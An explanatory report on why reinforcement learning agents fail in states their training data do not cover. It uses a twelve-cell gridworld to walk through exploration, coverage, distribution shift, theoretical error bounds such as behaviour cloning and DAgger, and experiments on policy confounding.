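# Why reinforcement learning agents fail in states missing from their training data

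## How a reinforcement learning agent makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action. The environment (a game, a simulator, a robot's surroundings) then moves to a new situation and returns a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, the agent adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten world champions at Go, and researchers also use this approach to control robots.

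Most machine learning starts from an existing data set. A reinforcement learning agent has to get its examples by acting, so its current behaviour determines what it learns from next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the usual loop in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent collects experience, typically with its latest rule of behaviour, uses that experience to improve the rule, and repeats. The data leave out situations that the rule never leads to or that the training environment never allows. If the trained agent ends up in one of them anyway, it still produces an action, but it has not tested that action in training.

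### A world of twelve cells

Researchers often study such questions in gridworlds, toy environments made of square cells. Here is one with twelve:

```
         C
         B
         A
1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
S                 G
```

Everything around the twelve cells is wall. Each run, or episode, begins with the agent in cell 1 (S). The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for entering cell 7, the goal (G), which ends the episode. Cells A, B and C form a dead end, and cells 8 and 9 continue the corridor past the goal.

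A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. In this world, the state is just the agent's cell. In *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* (Lewis, Moll and Kavraki, 2019), the state for a simulated robot arm lists the joint angles, their speeds and accelerations, and the target's position. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The best policy here is to go right in cells 1 to 6, left in cells 8 and 9, and down in the passage. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. The best policy always produces the same trajectory, six moves from cell 1 to cell 7, with a total reward of 10 − 6 = 4.

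The *value function* is the learned estimate of future reward, either from a state, V(s), or from an action taken in a state, Q(s, a). If the agent follows the best policy from then on, the correct V(4) is 7, because three moves remain. The correct Q(4, right) is also 7, while Q(4, up) is 5, because stepping into A and back wastes two moves. Many algorithms learn Q and take the action with the highest estimate, so an error in the estimates can make the agent choose the wrong action. At C, the correct values are 4 for down and 3 for up. An agent with these values swapped would keep bumping into the wall at the end of the passage until something stopped the episode.

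With so few cells, a table could hold every value, and the entry for a cell the agent never visits would keep its starting number. Realistic problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the values instead. The network always outputs a value for C, but that value may be sensible or absurd because it depends on weights that training has fitted mostly to other cells.

The *visitation distribution* of a policy π, written d^π, is the share of time the policy spends in each state. Under the best policy, with no randomness, the agent makes one sixth of its moves from each of cells 1 to 6 and none from the other cells.

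### Collecting and keeping experience

In *on-policy* learning, the policy that the agent is improving must also collect the data, while *off-policy* learning can use data collected by other policies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the policy the agent is learning the *target policy* and the policy that acts in the environment the *behavior policy*. The behavior policy is most often an earlier version of the agent, but it can also be a human demonstrator or a conventional controller.

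An off-policy agent stores its past experience in a *replay buffer* and draws training samples from it. Each item is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. After many rounds of training, the buffer holds data from many successive policies, so its data is broader than what the latest policy would collect alone. But the buffer has limited space. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits* that standard buffers work as queues, so the oldest experience is removed first, and a small buffer ends up with samples from a few very similar policies. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave one of their agents a buffer of the latest 10,000 transitions. An episode in the twelve-cell world takes six or seven moves, so the buffer would hold roughly the last 1,500 episodes.

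Keeping old data forever also has a drawback. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers a buffer that stores the openings of successful attempts as starting points for new ones. A buffer that fills early in training and then stays fixed can help for a while. But as the policy improves, it visits different states, and the stored openings may no longer resemble them. A buffer of limited size therefore has to balance the breadth of old data against the relevance of recent data.

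The most important property of the training data is *coverage*, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that matter for a given policy. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) includes maps of the buffers that different exploration methods filled in a grid with two rooms. One method spread its visits fairly evenly once the agent had reached the distant regions. Another left visits concentrated near the start and in the connecting corridors. Coverage is a matter of degree, so two buffers can contain much the same set of states and still give a learner very different amounts of evidence about the far room.

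(There is also *offline* learning, in which the agent gets a fixed data set and cannot add to it. The loop is cut there, and whatever the data set lacks stays missing.)

### Why samples pile up on a few paths

An agent that always took the action it currently prefers would never learn about the others. The common remedy is to make it choose at random some of the time. Suppose the agent in the twelve-cell world has learned the best policy and chooses at random in 10% of its moves. A random choice is equally likely to be any of the four actions, so each of the three other actions has probability 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025, and the preferred action has the remaining 0.925.

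How often will this agent see cell C? From cell 4 it must go up three times in a row, against its preference each time. The chance is 0.025³, or about 0.0000156. If it gets one opportunity per episode, as it passes cell 4, then 10,000 episodes should yield 0.16 arrivals at C. About six such training runs out of seven would contain no visit to C at all. (The exact expectation is nearer 0.2, because an agent that bumps into a wall or turns back gets a second try. The conclusion is the same.)

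The result depends heavily on the amount of randomness:

| Share of random choices | Chance of one particular deviation | Chance of three in a row | Expected arrivals at C in 10,000 passes of cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 in 64 | 156 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 1 in 64 million | 0.00016 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training often runs down this table from top to bottom. Leike and colleagues lowered the random share of one agent from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 of a million steps. Suau and colleagues took theirs from 100% to zero in 20,000. Both schedules are reasonable if the aim is a high score, since random moves cost reward once the agent knows the way. They also mean that the data thin out around the preferred path just as the policy settles. (Suau and colleagues argue that such narrow data can also teach the agent false correlations, which they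 call policy confounding.)

C is only three steps off the path. In a large world most states are much further away, and an agent can spend nearly all its time in a few states. *Unsupervised Basis Function Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (Barker and Ras, 2017) considers a square grid of any size with no inner walls, and a policy that assigns each cell one fixed action at random. Each new cell has a one in four chance of sending the agent straight back to the previous cell. On average, the agent therefore visits fewer than about five cells before it starts repeating them, however big the grid is.

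They also prove a result for worlds with no layout, where each action in each state leads to a state drawn at random. If both the world and the policy are close to deterministic and the number of states S is large, the agent will probably spend nearly all its time in a set of at most K·√(πS/8)·ln S states. Here π is the number 3.14, and K is a constant above 1. A larger K makes the bound looser but more likely to hold. With K = 2 and a million states, the bound is about 17,300 states, less than 2% of the total.

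Concentration does not always occur, and Barker and Ras give counterexamples. If the agent is moved to a random cell whenever it reaches the goal, a policy that reaches the goal often must also visit every cell at some minimum rate. A maze whose only route winds through most of the grid has a similar effect. They note that such cases are somewhat contrived, at least in deterministic worlds.

The concentration is useful for their purpose because an algorithm with little memory can use that memory for the few states the agent visits. But the error measure in their guarantees weights each state by how often the agent is there, so a value function can score nearly perfectly on that measure and still be very wrong about C.

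### What the environment shuts out

Cells 8 and 9 are missing from the data for a different reason. The episode ends at cell 7, the goal, so no agent can reach them, whatever its policy and however much it explores. Ending the episode at the goal is a rule about scoring, but it also keeps two of the corridor's nine cells out of the data, which the designer may never have considered.

Ordinary design choices often make states unreachable. If the designer ended every episode after 20 moves, the agent could never reach the end of a side passage 30 cells long. A safety filter that blocked "up" in cell 4 would keep A, B and C out of the data, just as a wall would. A fixed starting point can also limit what the agent reaches. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) shows a small grid in which the agent always starts in the same place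 and every available action moves it to the right. The agent therefore can't reach two corners on the left or a patch behind a wall, even though it could easily get to the goal from the upper left corner.

Such limits can go unnoticed for years, even in shared test problems. Lewis and colleagues looked at "Reacher" tasks, in which a robot arm must bring its tip to a target point. In the common versions, the targets all come from a box above a table that is much smaller than the space the arm can reach. Descriptions of the task often left this out, and they noticed it by reading the public code.

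More exploration helps with C but not with cell 8. The agent can get data on cell 8 only if someone notices that the limit exists and then changes the environment.

### Usual path, out of trajectory, unreachable

The twelve cells fall into three groups. Cells 1 to 6 and the goal lie on the trained policy's usual path. A, B and C are *out-of-trajectory* states, which can be reached in the training environment but which the trained policy doesn't normally visit. Cells 8 and 9 are *unreachable*, meaning no policy could have reached them.

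Witty and colleagues formalize this using a small probability α. A state is on-policy if the agent visits it with probability greater than α when following its own policy from a permitted start. A state is reachable if the agent would visit it with probability greater than α under some policy. They call reachable states that are not on-policy "off-policy", and all remaining states unreachable. The term "out-of-trajectory", which follows the usage of Suau and colleagues, avoids confusion with off-policy learning. The classification depends on α. With 10% random moves, the agent enters cell A in roughly 3 episodes out of 100 and cell B in fewer than 1 out of 1,000, so at α = 0.001 cell A would count as on-policy and cell B would not.

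"Out-of-trajectory" states can include ones the agent visited earlier in training, so the term doesn't mean the same as "unvisited", which describes states absent or almost absent from the training data. Early in training, when every move is random, the agent enters C about once in every 64 passes of cell 4, so C may well have been in the data then. Later the buffer deletes those transitions, and thousands of updates on cells 1 to 6 change the network's weights with no data from C to correct its output there. Suau and colleagues describe this as a kind of forgetting, in which the agent loses information that mattered under its earlier policies and no longer matters under the current one.

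Witty and colleagues observe that off-policy states "may have unknowingly been visited during training", and that an outside evaluator often has no access to the training episodes. So when a trained agent acts badly in a state like C, as agents in their experiments did, it may never have learned the right move, or it may have learned it and then forgotten it. Without the logs, the evaluator can be sure that the agent had no experience of a state only if that state is unreachable.

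### A gap in the data and a change in the world

The failures described so far come from states missing from the training data, while the environment stays the same. An agent can also fail because the environment has changed. The literature often calls both problems "distributional shift".

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to keep them apart. They write one step of interaction as a joint probability over the state s, the observation o that the agent receives, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r, and split it into factors:

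p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor corresponds to a component that could change, with p(s) standing for the distribution of states at the start of an episode. In the twelve-cell world the five possible changes might look like this:

- initial-state distribution: episodes begin in cell 3 instead of cell 1
- observation mechanism: a faulty sensor reports cell 5 as cell 4
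- policy implementation: the same network runs on cheaper hardware, and rounding alters some of its choices
- transition dynamics: cell 5 becomes slippery
- reward mechanism: the goal pays 1 instead of 10

Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for a change in at least one of these components. Obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule involve no shift, but replacing that rule with random moves does. When the agent updates its policy and starts to visit different states, there is also no shift, because the data change while every component stays the same. In their terms, a mismatch between a fixed data set and the states that a learned policy visits is a coverage problem. Levine and colleagues use the phrase more broadly and count that same mismatch as a central case of distributional shift. From here on, "distribution shift" has the broader meaning of any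 difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the situations the agent meets later.

A standard example of a changed world is the lava gridworld of Leike and colleagues. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step and has at most 100 steps. It trains on one fixed layout, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. They trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each: Rainbow, which learns off-policy, and A2C, which learns on-policy. In the test layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5, even with the worst quarter of the training runs left out. Any agent that reached the goal within 50 steps would have scored at least zero. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

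Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that is fixed when the episode begins as part of the initial state. By that rule, the lava world shifts the initial-state distribution between training and test. So does any experiment that places a trained agent in cell C, while an experiment that uses a patch of ice to push the agent off its path changes the transition dynamics. In these two kinds of experiment, though, the change is only a way to get the agent to the state being tested. Suau and colleagues make this point about their own altered environments, noting that the new trajectories were possible, and even probable, in the original environment.

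It is more useful to check whether the right behaviour has changed. At C the right move is down, as it was throughout training, so the agent could have learned it if its data had covered that cell. In the lava world, a step that was safe in training now ends in the lava. Unreachable states fall between these two cases, because an agent can get into cell 8 only if somebody alters the environment, but the corridor works the same way there as it does elsewhere.

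The rest of this report deals mainly with failures of the first kind, where there is a gap in the data. The rules of movement and reward stay the same, but a slip, a push or a new starting point puts the agent in a state its training data did not cover.

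## What can be proved about errors outside the training data

Theorists have proved limits on how much reward an agent can lose in states missing from its training data, and have shown that under some conditions no useful limit exists. Many of these results depend on comparing how much time two policies spend in each state.

### The performance difference lemma

J(π) is the total reward that policy π collects on average from the usual starting states. Many proofs discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. The visitation distribution d^π then discounts later steps in the same way. The *advantage* of an action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much reward the agent gains or loses on average by taking action a once in state s and then following π, rather than following π throughout.

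Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now known as the performance difference lemma. For any old policy π and any new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^π(s, a) over the states and actions of π′

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, which is 100 if γ = 0.99.

The lemma can be proved by adding up one term for each step in a run of π′, using the old policy's values throughout. Each term is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state, and its average is the advantage of the chosen action. When the terms are added up, with later ones discounted, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. The sum is the total discounted reward of π′ minus the old policy's value at the start.

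The twelve-cell world has no discounting, so the difference is the sum of the advantages along the new policy's run. In this example, the old policy is the best one, worth 4 points. The new policy differs only in cell 4, where it goes up half the time and right the other half. Going up has an advantage of 5 − 7 = −2, and the new policy's other actions have an advantage of zero. The new policy goes up from cell 4 once per episode on average, so it is worth 4 − 2 = 2 points.

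The learner has only estimates of the advantages, though, and it fitted them to the states and actions of the old policy, which never went up in cell 4. If the network puts Q(4, up) at 9 instead of 5, the estimates predict a gain of 2 points from every detour, but each detour loses 2. This error didn't affect the old policy's return, because that policy never took the detour. Training weighted errors by how often the old policy visited them, but the lemma weights them by the new policy's visits.

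Kakade and Langford also point out that an agent can find almost nothing to improve in the states it visits and still be far from the best policy. A small change to a policy changes its reward in proportion to the average advantage over the states it currently visits. But the gap between its reward and the best policy's depends on the average advantage over the states the best policy visits. In one of their examples, with two states, the agent learns to stay in one state. Its share of time in the other falls from 20% to as little as one in ten million, and learning there almost stops.

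They also prove how far a learner can safely change its policy using data from the old one. Suppose it follows the new policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. For small α, the guaranteed improvement is a gain proportional to α minus a penalty proportional to α². The gain comes from the new policy's average advantage over the old one in the states the old policy visits, and the penalty accounts for the change in the states visited. The safe value of α can be tiny. With γ = 0.9, an average advantage of 0.1, and rewards and policy values both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their formula sets α at 0.0025 and guarantees an improvement of 0.00125.

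### How errors compound

*Behavior cloning* trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on how much worse the policy can perform than the expert grows with the square of the length of the run.

Let a run last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the expert in a state taken from the expert's own runs. The bound then takes three steps:

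1. Until its first error, the clone is in states that the expert visits, so the error rate ε applies. The chance of a first error somewhere in the run is at most εT.
2. After that error, the clone may be in a state that no recorded run contains. The data put no limit on its error rate there, so the proof allows for a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in all.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

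With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10. If cost grew only as εT, it would be about 0.1. Doubling T raises these figures to 40 and 0.2.

The bound is pessimistic, but mistakes can indeed grow quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recall an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence item by item and takes each output as its next input, so one wrong output can spoil many later ones. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes in this example is about 4.7. This is roughly half the bound, as one would expect if the first error tends to come around the middle of the run.

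In the twelve-cell world, two clones of the best policy can both slip from cell 4 into A once in a thousand episodes and then behave differently. The first clone's network outputs "down" in A, so the clone loses 2 points by slipping. The second clone's network outputs "up" in A, B and C, so the clone bumps into the end wall until a time limit stops the episode. Both have the same error rate on the expert's states, and a test on the expert's recordings would not distinguish them, so the proof has to allow for either.

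### Collecting data on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to close this gap. It works as follows:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a first policy on them.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into. (The expert may take over some of the steps in early rounds.)
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to all the earlier data.
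4. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

The final policy is the one that does best in validation. The expert's answers now cover the learner's mistakes, so if the learner tends to slip into A, the data will soon contain "in A, go down".

The error rate ε now refers to states that the learner itself visits, and this changes the proof. Imagine runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if the two would act differently at that step. If they would, the cost rises by at most u, which is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert acts from then on. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most uTε. (This is the logic of the performance difference lemma, with the expert's advantages averaged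 over the learner's states.)

The rate is linear only if u stays small as T grows, which is called *recoverability*. The twelve-cell world satisfies this condition with u = 2, because no wrong move wastes more than two moves if the agent plays correctly afterwards. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.2. On the edge of a cliff, one wrong step can ruin every step that follows, so u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of states it would have been in without the mistake.

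DAgger's guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The learner must be able to represent a policy that imitates the expert well on all the collected states, or ε will be large. Someone also has to supply the expert's answers, which can be expensive or impossible.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the theoretical case for asking the expert for extra answers is weaker than it looked. The usual analysis bounds the average chance of an error per step and multiplies it by the number of steps, T, to bound the chance of an error in the run. They instead train the clone with the *log loss*, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the expert's action, and bound the errors of a whole run at once. With n recorded runs, a choice among |Π| policies and no queries to the expert, the clone's expected shortfall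 is then of the order of T·log|Π|/n, which is linear in T.

Their result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and that the policies share parameters across time steps. If each step has a separate policy, the T² reappears. The T² is also unavoidable in general when the expert acts partly at random, although a condition similar to recoverability can remove it. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, they scaled the rewards to make runs of different lengths comparable, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

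The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues prove that a clone with enough data will seldom leave the expert's path, but they don't guarantee what it will do if it leaves. They also acknowledge that, in practice, cloning is probably unstable and querying the expert probably helps, for reasons that the assumptions in existing theory are often too coarse to capture.

### Measuring coverage by a ratio

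In most reinforcement learning, the data come from a mixture of policies with no expert among them. What matters then is how the time a new policy π spends in each state compares with the share of the data from that state. If d^D is the distribution of the data, the *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

C_π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, states that the average error under the new policy is at most C_π times the average error on the data. This is because each state's error has at most C_π times as much weight in the new average as in the average on the data.

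If 0.1% of the data come from a region where the new policy spends 20% of its time, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200. This assumes that visits are spread in the same way within the region; otherwise the largest ratio is higher. With an average training error of 0.01, the average error under the new policy can be as high as 200 × 0.01 = 2. It reaches 2 if the estimates are wrong by 10 inside the region and exact everywhere else, because the average error is then 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 over the data and 0.2 × 10 = 2 under the new policy.

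If the region has no data, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound on the error. The estimates there could be off by 10 or by 10 million, and the training error would be zero in both cases.

Poor coverage also increases the amount of data needed for an accurate estimate. In one of the bounds that Jiang and Xie derive for estimating a policy's total reward, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C_π/n), where n is the number of samples, so a ratio of 200 requires 200 times as much data as a ratio of 1 to guarantee the same accuracy. The coefficient describes the distribution the data are drawn from, so it can be finite even when the data omit a state the policy visits. With 10% random moves in the twelve-cell world, about one move in 400,000 takes place in cell C. For a policy that spends half its time there, the ratio of the visits is about 200,000, but most of the 10,000-episode training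 runs described earlier would never reach C.

Covering states is still far easier than covering whole trajectories. *Importance sampling*, a classical way to judge a new policy from old runs, weights each run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. If the old policy chose between two actions at random for 100 steps, the chance that one of its runs matches a given deterministic policy throughout is 1 in 2^100. Jiang and Xie consider a world with only one state, where such data should intuitively be ample, and the ratio C_π is indeed only 2.

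More data fixes only part of the problem. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies learners that can approximate the true function but not represent it exactly. Suppose the best available function is off by at most 0.03 everywhere, so its average squared error is at most 0.0009 on any distribution. Even with infinite data, ordinary least squares may settle on a different function, whose squared error under the new distribution is close to 200 × 0.0009 = 0.18 if the density ratio between the two distributions is 200. In the paper's construction, this function is exact on most of the training distribution and has all its error in the part that the new distribution emphasizes, so it fits the training data as well as the better function does.

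They also found a method that avoids this multiplication. It compares candidate functions only at points where their predictions clearly differ, and with enough data it lowers the limit to 17 × 0.0009, or about 0.015. But the method does not appear to be computationally tractable as they describe it.

One way to get a guarantee even where the ratio is infinite is to restrict the functions that the learner can represent. If its estimates are weighted sums of a few features, the data only need to cover the combinations of features that matter. In the twelve-cell world, the correct value of every cell other than the goal is 10 minus its distance from the goal. If the designer chooses this distance as the feature, a learner that fits a straight line to it can work out the line from cells 1 to 6, and because of that choice it will be right about C and even about the unreachable cell 8.

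### Learning when the data cover only some policies

The bounds on C_π so far concern one fixed policy. A learner that chooses among many policies has a harder task because it tends to choose one whose estimate is too high. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a one-step choice between several arms of a slot machine. An arm with very few samples may look best by luck, and the learner then picks it, even with plenty of data on a better arm. To rule this out, the data would have to cover every policy the learner might choose. This is infeasible when each action leads to a new branch of a tree. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, so some policy has a ratio of at least a million whatever the data.

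The standard approach is *pessimism*, in which the learner computes a lower confidence limit on each policy's value and picks the policy with the highest limit. Policies that the data cover poorly have wide margins of error, so the learner tends not to pick them. The guarantee then depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which could be the best policy or a decent one. Theorists call coverage of that one policy *partial coverage*.

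These theorems also make assumptions about the *function class*, the set of value functions that the learner can represent. *Realizability* means that the class contains the true value function. *Bellman completeness* is stricter. It means that if any function in the class is used to value the next state and the reward is added, the expected result is also in the class. Many algorithms repeatedly fit their estimates to such targets, and without completeness the errors can spread from one estimate to the next (the later section on fixed data sets discusses this problem). Completeness is an awkward assumption because adding functions to the class can break it.

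Realizability is not enough, even with excellent coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) constructs worlds with two actions in which C_π is at most 16 for every policy. The learner chooses between two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. The number of samples any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. These data create false correlations between reachable and unreachable states, which take a great many samples to untangle. In a second construction, the data come only from states that policies do reach, and learning is still infeasible in general.

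Partial coverage suffices if the function class contains the value function of *every* policy and is complete for the policy one hopes to match, as Jiang and Xie show. Many practical algorithms, however, estimate only Q\*, the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that completeness does not make partial coverage sufficient for these algorithms.

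In the counterexample, the agent first chooses between actions u and v. One gives an average reward of 0.5 and leads to room A, and the other gives a slightly higher average reward, 0.5 + Δ, and leads to room B. On the way to either room, the agent passes through one of a very large number of intermediate states. In room B, action z gives a reward of 1. In room A, z gives 0, while one of the actions x and y gives 1 and the other gives −2. The data contain many examples of u, v and z, but none of x or y.

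The best policy is to go to room B and choose z, and the data cover it well, with a ratio of 2. But the learner has to find out which first action leads there. Learning this from the difference in reward takes about 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 if Δ = 0.01. The learner could instead trace the route, but each record covers only one step, so the same intermediate state would have to appear both as the end of one step and as the start of another. With S states, that takes about √S samples. Knowing the value functions doesn't help, because both rooms have value 1 for an agent that knows whether x or y is the good action in room A. Until it has enough samples, the learner can only guess, and it loses about 0.5 on average out of a possible 1.5.

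This is hard because the data don't cover actions x and y, even though the best policy never uses them. If the data did cover them, the learner could earn 1 in either room and would lose only Δ by making the wrong first choice.

Liu and colleagues also identify extra assumptions that make learning feasible. One is a clear gap in value between the best action and the second best. Another is a penalty for straying from a given reference policy, which changes the goal to maximizing reward minus the penalty. With that penalty, halving the error takes about four times as much data, where the previous bound implied sixteen. They note that earlier work had already shown that completeness and partial coverage suffice when the class consists of weighted sums of fixed features.

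*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) covers problems in which the agent must also respect limits, for example on safety or resources. Checking the limits normally means evaluating every policy the learner tries, including ones the data don't cover. The paper's method avoids this by learning the ratio d^π/d^D directly. The method requires one class of functions that contains this ratio for the best policy, another that contains the value function of every policy, and a known upper bound on the ratio.

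| Result | Policies the data cover | What the function class must satisfy | Feasible in large worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues | all | contains every policy's value function | no |
| Jiang and Xie | the one to be matched | contains every policy's value function; complete for the policy to be matched | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | the best | contains Q*; complete | no |
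| Liu and colleagues | the best | contains Q*; complete; large gap between best and second-best action | yes |
| Ko and colleagues | the best | contains every policy's value function and the best policy's ratio | yes, with limits on behavior |

"Feasible" here refers to the amount of data. Some of the methods behind these results would take far too much computation to run with a neural network. Practitioners also can't easily check whether a network meets any of the conditions in the third column.

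### From worst cases to actual networks

A lower bound can prove that every algorithm fails in at least one environment from a specially built family. An upper bound proves that the loss cannot exceed a certain value. Neither determines how a particular network will extrapolate to particular states missing from its training data.

Take a second learner in the twelve-cell world, which fits a straight line to the cell's column number instead of its distance from the goal. The line V = 3 + column is exactly right for cells 1 to 6, so this learner also has zero training error. It gives A, B and C a value of 7 each, and an agent that relies on it has no reason to prefer down to up in the passage. It gives 11 for cell 8 and 12 for cell 9. An agent placed in cell 8 would therefore walk away from the goal right next to it, and then keep bumping into the wall at the end of the corridor. (In the reachable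 cells, column number predicts value perfectly only because the agent keeps to the corridor, which makes this a small case of policy confounding.)

Both learners had the same data, the same training error and the same infinite ratio at C, so any bound based only on those numbers is the same for both. They differ in how they generalize. How a deep network generalizes depends on its architecture, its inputs and the details of training, and is harder to determine than the slope of a line.

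Jiang and Xie note that the ratio C_π is generally unknown, because it depends on where the environment would take the new policy. Researchers have to put a trained network in a state like C to find out what it does there.

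## Experiments on how experience narrows during training

In the twelve-cell world, a value estimate based on column number works as long as the agent keeps to the corridor. Suau and colleagues built three small environments to test whether neural networks learn such shortcuts during training. Some of their agents got better at handling states off their usual path, then got worse, even though they still did well on the path.

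### The Frozen T-Maze

In the *Frozen T-Maze*, the agent starts on the left and sees a green or purple signal. It then has to move right to one of two goals. It gains 1 point if the goal's color matches the signal, loses 1 if it doesn't, and loses 0.1 for every step. It sees its location at each step but sees the signal only in the first cell. The network's input includes past observations, so the agent can remember the signal.

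While the agent still wanders about at random, it needs that memory, because its location reveals nothing about the signal. Once it has learned the task, it may settle on the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on its location reveals the signal, and the network can ignore the memory without losing any reward. (The maze has other shortest routes. The shortcut works only if the two routes that the agent settles on don't overlap.)

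The need for memory disappears as the agent comes to take the usual route for each signal more consistently. Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes the usual route for the signal with probability q and the other route otherwise. On the upper route, the probability that the signal was green is q. An agent that always goes from there to the green goal earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, while an agent that remembers the signal always earns 1.

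| Probability q of taking the usual route | Average reward at the goal, going by location | Gain from remembering the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

At q = 1, the training data no longer contain a single case in which ignoring the signal costs anything.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze. The ice makes the agent slide between the upper and lower rows. In training with q = 1, every visit to the lower row followed a purple signal. On the ice, an agent that has seen green slides into the lower row, so the probability that the signal was purple drops from 1 to 0 there. An agent that chooses its goal by location now picks the wrong one every time and gets −1, while an agent that remembers the signal still gets +1.

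A low score on the ice could have other causes, so they also checked whether the network had stopped using the signal. They fed it the same stack of ten past observations twice, once with the color switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell, near the end of the maze. By 30,000 steps the effect there had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared. In the first cell, where the agent chooses its route, the effect kept growing. So the agent had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and later lost that ability.

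### Markov and π-Markov representations

The formal account starts from a *state representation* Φ(s), which keeps only some of the variables that describe a state. In the maze, the full state is the history of locations, actions and signals.

A representation is *Markov* if it contains enough information to predict the reward and the next representation for every state and every action. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any of its variables would make it no longer Markov. In the Frozen T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

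For a representation to be *π-Markov*, the same predictions need to hold only in the states that policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. Under the best policy, which has two separate routes, the current location is enough from the second cell on. If a policy never moves, the π-Markov representation can be empty, because the agent always gets the same reward in the same place.

To separate real causes from habits of the policy, Suau and colleagues use the *do-operator*, a piece of notation from the study of causality. Ordinary conditioning on Φ(s) means looking at the cases that the policy produces. Writing do(Φ(s)) means setting those variables by hand and considering every state that shares their values, including states the policy never visits. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

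R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next representation. Under the best policy, an agent that has reached the green goal always gets +1. If somebody places the agent at the green goal, it may get +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either color.

Their main theorem is that the policy must confound any π-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. If the policy did not confound it, the representation's predictions would hold in all states that share the same values of those variables, visited or not, so it would be Markov. The minimal representation would then contain an unnecessary variable, which contradicts its definition.

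The theorem doesn't establish that a network will end up with the smaller representation. The larger one predicts equally well on the usual path, and a network could go on using it. Whether training removes the extra variable depends on the algorithm and the data, which is why the experiments matter. (A table of values runs no such risk, because each full state has its own entry.)

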